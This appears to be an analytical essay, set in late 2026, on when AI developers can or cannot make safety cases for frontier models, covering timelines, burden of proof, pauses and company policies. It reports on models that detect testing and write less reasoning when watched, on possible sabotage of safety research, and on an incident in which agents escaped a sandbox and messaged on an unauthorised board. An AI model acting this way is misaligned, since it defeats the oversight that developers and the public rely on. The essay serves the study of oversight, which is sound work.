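In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested that there may be less time than Greenblatt's four years, which already seemed short when he wrote. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace even the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone in Greenblatt's argument, before 2028. His four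 years run until 2029.

Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4 percent. A forecast that changes so much in three months could change again. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting, but puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at only somewhat under half.

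Lifland and colleagues share both of Greenblatt's worries. They say that companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their researchers, and that China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and perhaps its weights.

Faster safety research doesn't help if AI capabilities research speeds up just as much. Suppose a high-assurance case would take ten years of safety research at the old pace, and AI that needs one would arrive after four. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the case takes five years and the dangerous AI arrives in two. To finish in time, AI would have to speed up safety research at least two and a half times as much as it speeds up capabilities research. Current models do their best research where they can test whether an idea has worked, which is possible for much of the work on making AI more capable but much less so for finding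 out whether a model is scheming.

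## When a developer should conclude that no safety case can be made

A developer that can't finish a safety case can always say it needs more time, and sometimes it will be right. But companies may have to decide about very capable models within a year or two, so they need a way to tell when more work won't make an argument sound in time. That conclusion would apply only to one model in one use. A sound case might still be possible for a later model, or for the same model in a narrower use.

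### Signs that the attempt is failing

A safety case needs an objective, and nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. Greenblatt proposed 0.25 percent, but under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company's risk reports instead explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. By that test, no particular level of risk is too high if the benefits look large enough. A developer can detect the lack of an agreed limit by asking its reviewers what result would make them reject a release. If they can't say, or if they accept the same risk estimate and still disagree about the release, more evidence won't help. They should settle the limit before anyone sees the results, since afterwards they will be tempted to set it just above whatever risk the results show.

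The verdict may also depend mainly on what reviewers believed beforehand. Suppose two reviewers agree that the evidence is 20 times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. One starts with a 30 percent chance of scheming and ends at 2.1 percent. The other starts at 2 percent and ends at 0.1 percent. If the highest acceptable chance is 0.25 percent, they reach opposite verdicts. The evidence would have to be about 171 times as likely if the model is honest to satisfy the first reviewer.

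A developer can do this calculation in advance by asking reviewers to write down their estimates, working out how strong the evidence must be to convince the most doubtful of them, and comparing that with the strongest evidence its tests could provide. If the tests could never shift the odds by more than a factor of 20, the safety case will persuade only reviewers who were already nearly convinced.

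Evidence that depends on the model's cooperation is another problem. One warning sign is a result that changes with what the model believes about its audience. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less.

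The developer could set aside any evidence that a scheming model might have arranged: good behaviour in tests, low scores, harmless-looking written reasoning, and any safety research the model did itself. A proof about the sandbox's software might remain, if people had checked what it proved, and so might the results of attacks by a human red team. If the remaining evidence can't support the top claim, the developer is relying on the model's good faith. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should carefully consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

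Independent reviewers may be unable to confirm a safety case because the developer won't show them the evidence. The developer can fix that at any time by sharing it, but until then outsiders have little reason to accept its conclusion. The problem is more serious if reviewers see the evidence and decide it doesn't support the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. One rejection is a reason to look for better evidence. If reviewers reject the improved version for the same reason, the evidence they want may not exist yet.

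Even a sound argument is of little use if the model changes before anyone can update it. Anthropic's pilot report took six months. In 2026 the company released new Mythos models in April, June, September and November, so a case that took six months would be about two models behind. Anthropic has since produced its reports much faster, but partly by arguing that each model resembles the last.

The developer can check for this by comparing the date people start using a model with the date reviewers finish. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a goal, retired in October, under which the officer in charge of its policy could allow temporary internal use before the alignment audit was complete, and usually would. When it retired the goal, Anthropic also said it had tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

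Finally, incidents may keep revealing hazards that nobody listed. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. InfoCom reports that users' images leaked when a model in training later reached a public chatbot. A developer could easily have listed "escape from the sandbox" as a hazard and still missed both consequences.

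There is a simple way to estimate how incomplete such a list is, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during wartime codebreaking:

P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

Suppose a developer has recorded 20 incidents of 11 kinds, and eight of those kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 8/20, or 40 percent. If this figure isn't falling, the list of known kinds isn't getting close to complete. The estimate assumes that the possible kinds of incident stay the same, but a more capable model can cause new ones, so the true figure may be higher.

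A developer can set a limit, show reviewers its evidence and slow its releases without any scientific breakthrough. It should conclude that it can't make a safety case for a model in a particular use if, after it has taken these steps, the verdict still depends on reviewers' earlier opinions or on the model's good faith, or new kinds of incident keep appearing.

### Who has to prove what

A model that nobody has shown to be safe may still be harmless. In two cases, OpenAI has treated such a model differently from one with clear evidence against it. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. It released the earlier Astra even though, according to 80,000 Hours, testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI did have an argument for that release, based on safeguards.

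Buhl and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer in both cases. This is reasonable because the developer has most of the information and much to gain from a release, while people outside the company bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could also protect itself by not looking for problems. OpenAI accepts the principle at least in part. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that developers should have to demonstrate effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

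The objection is that a strict rule might hold back useful models forever, because nobody can prove a new technology harmless. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry partly avoid this problem, since under them a developer has to make a strong argument against sabotage only once sabotage is plausible. At first, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model can't do.

This seems a sensible way to divide the burden of proof. Somebody first needs a reason to think the model could do serious harm, and a failure to rule out a dangerous ability is reason enough. The developer then has to show that the model won't do that harm. It matters who decides that the danger is plausible, because a company that decides this alone can put off having to prove anything.

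The two findings also call for different responses. If a developer knows that its model tries to sabotage research, it should take the model out of use and warn others who might train a similar one. If it merely can't rule this out, it can reasonably keep studying the model under tight restrictions, but it shouldn't carry on as before just because sabotage hasn't been proven.

### Stopping until somebody knows how to continue

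People who want to pause AI development disagree about who should pause and what should end the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Governments would use the time to seek an international agreement, and nobody would build AI that threatens human survival until people knew with high confidence how to do it safely. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would want the US to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

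*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, gives the basic reason for restraint: safety research takes time, and each stage of AI development has to leave enough time for it.

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. One objection, made in the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), is that the bill would cover systems that already exist. A list of traits is a crude test, but an official may find it easier to check for a trait than to judge a complicated safety argument.

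That advantage matters to Alek Westover, who wants to slow AI down but thinks safety cases are the wrong way to do it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he considers a rule under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let the company continue. He expects them to give dangerous models a stamp of approval.

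If no compelling case is possible, though, strict auditors would reject every case, and the rule would amount to a complete halt. Westover also lists a halt as a danger, since a long pause might let an adversary get ahead. Which of the two happens depends largely on how independent the auditors are.

Westover's other main objection would apply even if auditors never made a mistake. A company that waits until a model is too dangerous to release may already have developed methods that a foreign government can steal. He would rather start slowing down now, with rules that don't require assessing a model. For example, a company might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or face a cap on the computing it spends on that research. These rules are easier to check, but they would restrict harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

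The best objection to any pause is that it has to end somehow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. That could happen if less careful developers caught up, or if the pause ended for political reasons before researchers had learned much. A joint halt would avoid some of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the US and China pause for a couple of years, with ways to check for cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls the plan worth reading but compares its picture of world leaders coming together to a fairy tale.

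### Continuing because a rival would

Greenblatt doesn't think a company that is notably more responsible than its rivals should stop on its own just because it can't make a high-assurance safety case. Pausing until it could would probably take many years, and the company would no longer be a frontier developer. If it kept going, it could use its powerful AI to reduce the risk from other developers' AI, even without being sure that its own was safe. The argument doesn't apply to a pause that binds all the major developers.

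The writer Scott Alexander has made a similar argument against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but expects it probably won't happen. Survival may then depend on the leading companies employing people who worry about alignment, and those people can't help from inside if they have stopped work or resigned. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks resigning and raising the alarm clearly works.

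Some simple arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Let C be the risk of disaster if the careful company leads, R the risk if a rival leads, and H the risk if everybody stops for long enough. Stopping alone lowers the expected risk if its chance of bringing about a general halt is greater than

(R − C) ÷ (R − H)

Suppose the risk is 10 percent with the careful company in front, 20 percent with the rival in front, and 2 percent after a general halt. Stopping unilaterally is then worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to a general halt is above about 56 percent. If the rival is nearly as careful, and the risk with it in front is 12 percent, the chance only needs to be above 20 percent.

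The case for continuing therefore depends on how much more careful the company is than its competitors, which its own leaders are badly placed to judge. Greenblatt himself expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason similarly. None of the companies will stop if each believes that the others are less careful.

The company's progress can also speed up its rivals. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and the market pushes others to copy them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough to justify encouraging that race.

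If US companies held new models back for another six months, their lead over China, which is often the lead people fear a pause would give up, might hardly change. Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and they rely on that progress. They train on the outputs of US models, buy training data later and more cheaply, and learn from published or stolen methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. It expects limits on computing to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

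This is useful evidence against the idea that any slowdown means defeat, though it relies on rough estimates and assumes that Chinese companies will keep depending on American work. It supports a slowdown of months much better than the pause of many years that Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance case would require. It also applies to the US as a whole, whereas a single American company that stopped would first lose its place to other American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart.

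### Keeping the model to narrower uses

A developer that can't defend general release might still be able to defend a narrower one, such as access for a few selected customers or use on one kind of task. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and it is now holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Limiting access is a natural response when the missing evidence is about jailbreaks, because fewer users means fewer attackers, and the developer can monitor those users more closely.

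Restricting a model to internal use is a weaker response to scheming or theft, because the model can still sabotage safety research and a thief can still steal its weights. Westover also worries that rules which block only releases would encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves, leaving the public less informed about what AI can do. The restriction therefore needs its own safety case, which has to cover what the model does for the company's staff.

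Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar conclusion about large internal deployments of models with advanced skills in machine learning research. It already reviewed safety cases before launching models that had reached certain dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 it said it was extending the reviews to these internal deployments because they could pose a risk too.

### Publishing the risk and going ahead

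Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report and then decide. The company argues that the total risk to society depends on all developers. If one stopped while the others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

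A developer can publish any result, however bad, and still proceed, because no rating in a risk report automatically stops a release. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, then released new models in September.

However, a company that doesn't have to prove safety has less reason to hide bad news. Under a rule that allowed release only with a "very low" rating, Anthropic would have faced strong pressure not to change that rating. Greenblatt also prefers tests that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that matter only if the result is reassuring. Publishing the risk can work if someone outside the company can act on it. At present, acting on it is mostly left to the company's own conscience, its customers and public opinion.

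Amodei proposes letting the US government block commercial releases, training and internal use if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports the idea but warns that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

### From a binding promise to a recommendation

Anthropic once publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels", as version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes. The first version, from 2023, would have required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

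The old policy also required something close to a safety case. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, a threshold called AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case". This had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

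Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. Version 3 and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keep the demand for a strong safety argument, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to these recommendations. It expects to meet some of them, including the one about sabotage, and has promised to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

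The timing is awkward, because Anthropic dropped a requirement shortly after saying it could barely rule out that the requirement applied. But the change also brought some improvements. Risk reports no longer have to wait until a model passes the threshold, and Anthropic must now get outside reviews of some of them.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. Still, readers had some reason to take the promise literally. A commenter on the post discusses an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its AI "if needed", and thinks it would be odd if that had secretly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

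The change could soon matter. Under the current policy, a model passes the threshold for automated research if progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress suggests that the company may already be near that threshold. If Anthropic crosses it, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, fuller records of AI development inside the company, and a risk report with outside review. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop, though Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

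### What companies do when they are not sure

| Company | What it says it will do | What weakens this | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | It could revise the policy | Wrote sabotage reports and found that no model had reached AI R&D-4 |
| Anthropic, since then | Publish its assessment of the risks and benefits | It makes no unconditional promise to meet its own recommendations | Delayed a training run and held back some general releases |
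| Google DeepMind | Review a safety case before certain launches | The company mostly judges the case itself | Extended its reviews to some internal uses |
| OpenAI | Slow or stop what it can't sufficiently safeguard | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Paused training, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released Astra |

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A model can presumably fail the review before launch, but without an outside reviewer, the public cannot tell how bad the safety argument would have to be for that to happen.

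OpenAI makes the plainest promise. Lehane writes that the company will slow or stop developing or deploying systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and that its Preparedness Framework requires this. But 80,000 Hours points out that since 2025 the framework has let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This exception would apply when competition was fiercest, which is when a firm promise would be most useful.

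### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He says that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory by January, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

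This is close to what a developer should do when it can't yet justify a training run. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in such a tight race. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group has also estimated the effects of these waiting periods.

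| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

*Median estimates, with high uncertainty.*

The delay might achieve things these figures don't measure. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Six weeks may be long enough to make theft noticeably harder, but it is very little time to learn how to tell whether a model is scheming.

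Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October filing for a stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

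### A ceiling that rises with the safeguards

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before the dangerous model exists. It also suggests that the limit should stay where it is if nobody can make the case. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' report of the same name (2026).

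The first threshold would be about whether developers can still monitor their models, which is a good place to start because so much other evidence depends on it. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

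InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an escape without exceeding the limit. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

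Companies might struggle to enforce an agreement to slow down, even if they wanted to. Holland & Knight warns that such an agreement among competitors could be an illegal restriction of output or innovation under US antitrust law, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. This legal risk is a practical reason for governments to take part, and a problem for any promise that depends on rivals making the same one.

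### Whether anyone has said when to give up

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the model's risk below a set threshold. But the company chooses the threshold, and the commitments are voluntary.

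Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't say what would change his mind. OpenAI's promise to stop what it can't sufficiently safeguard has a similar gap, because OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means.

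A company could close much of this gap by writing down in advance which findings would end its attempt to make a safety case, and who outside the training team would decide whether they had occurred. Greenblatt suggested something similar in 2025. He wrote that a company that really meant to pause could publish a clear policy, or at least explain it to its employees, and ask them to hold the company to it, but that no company had done so at the time.
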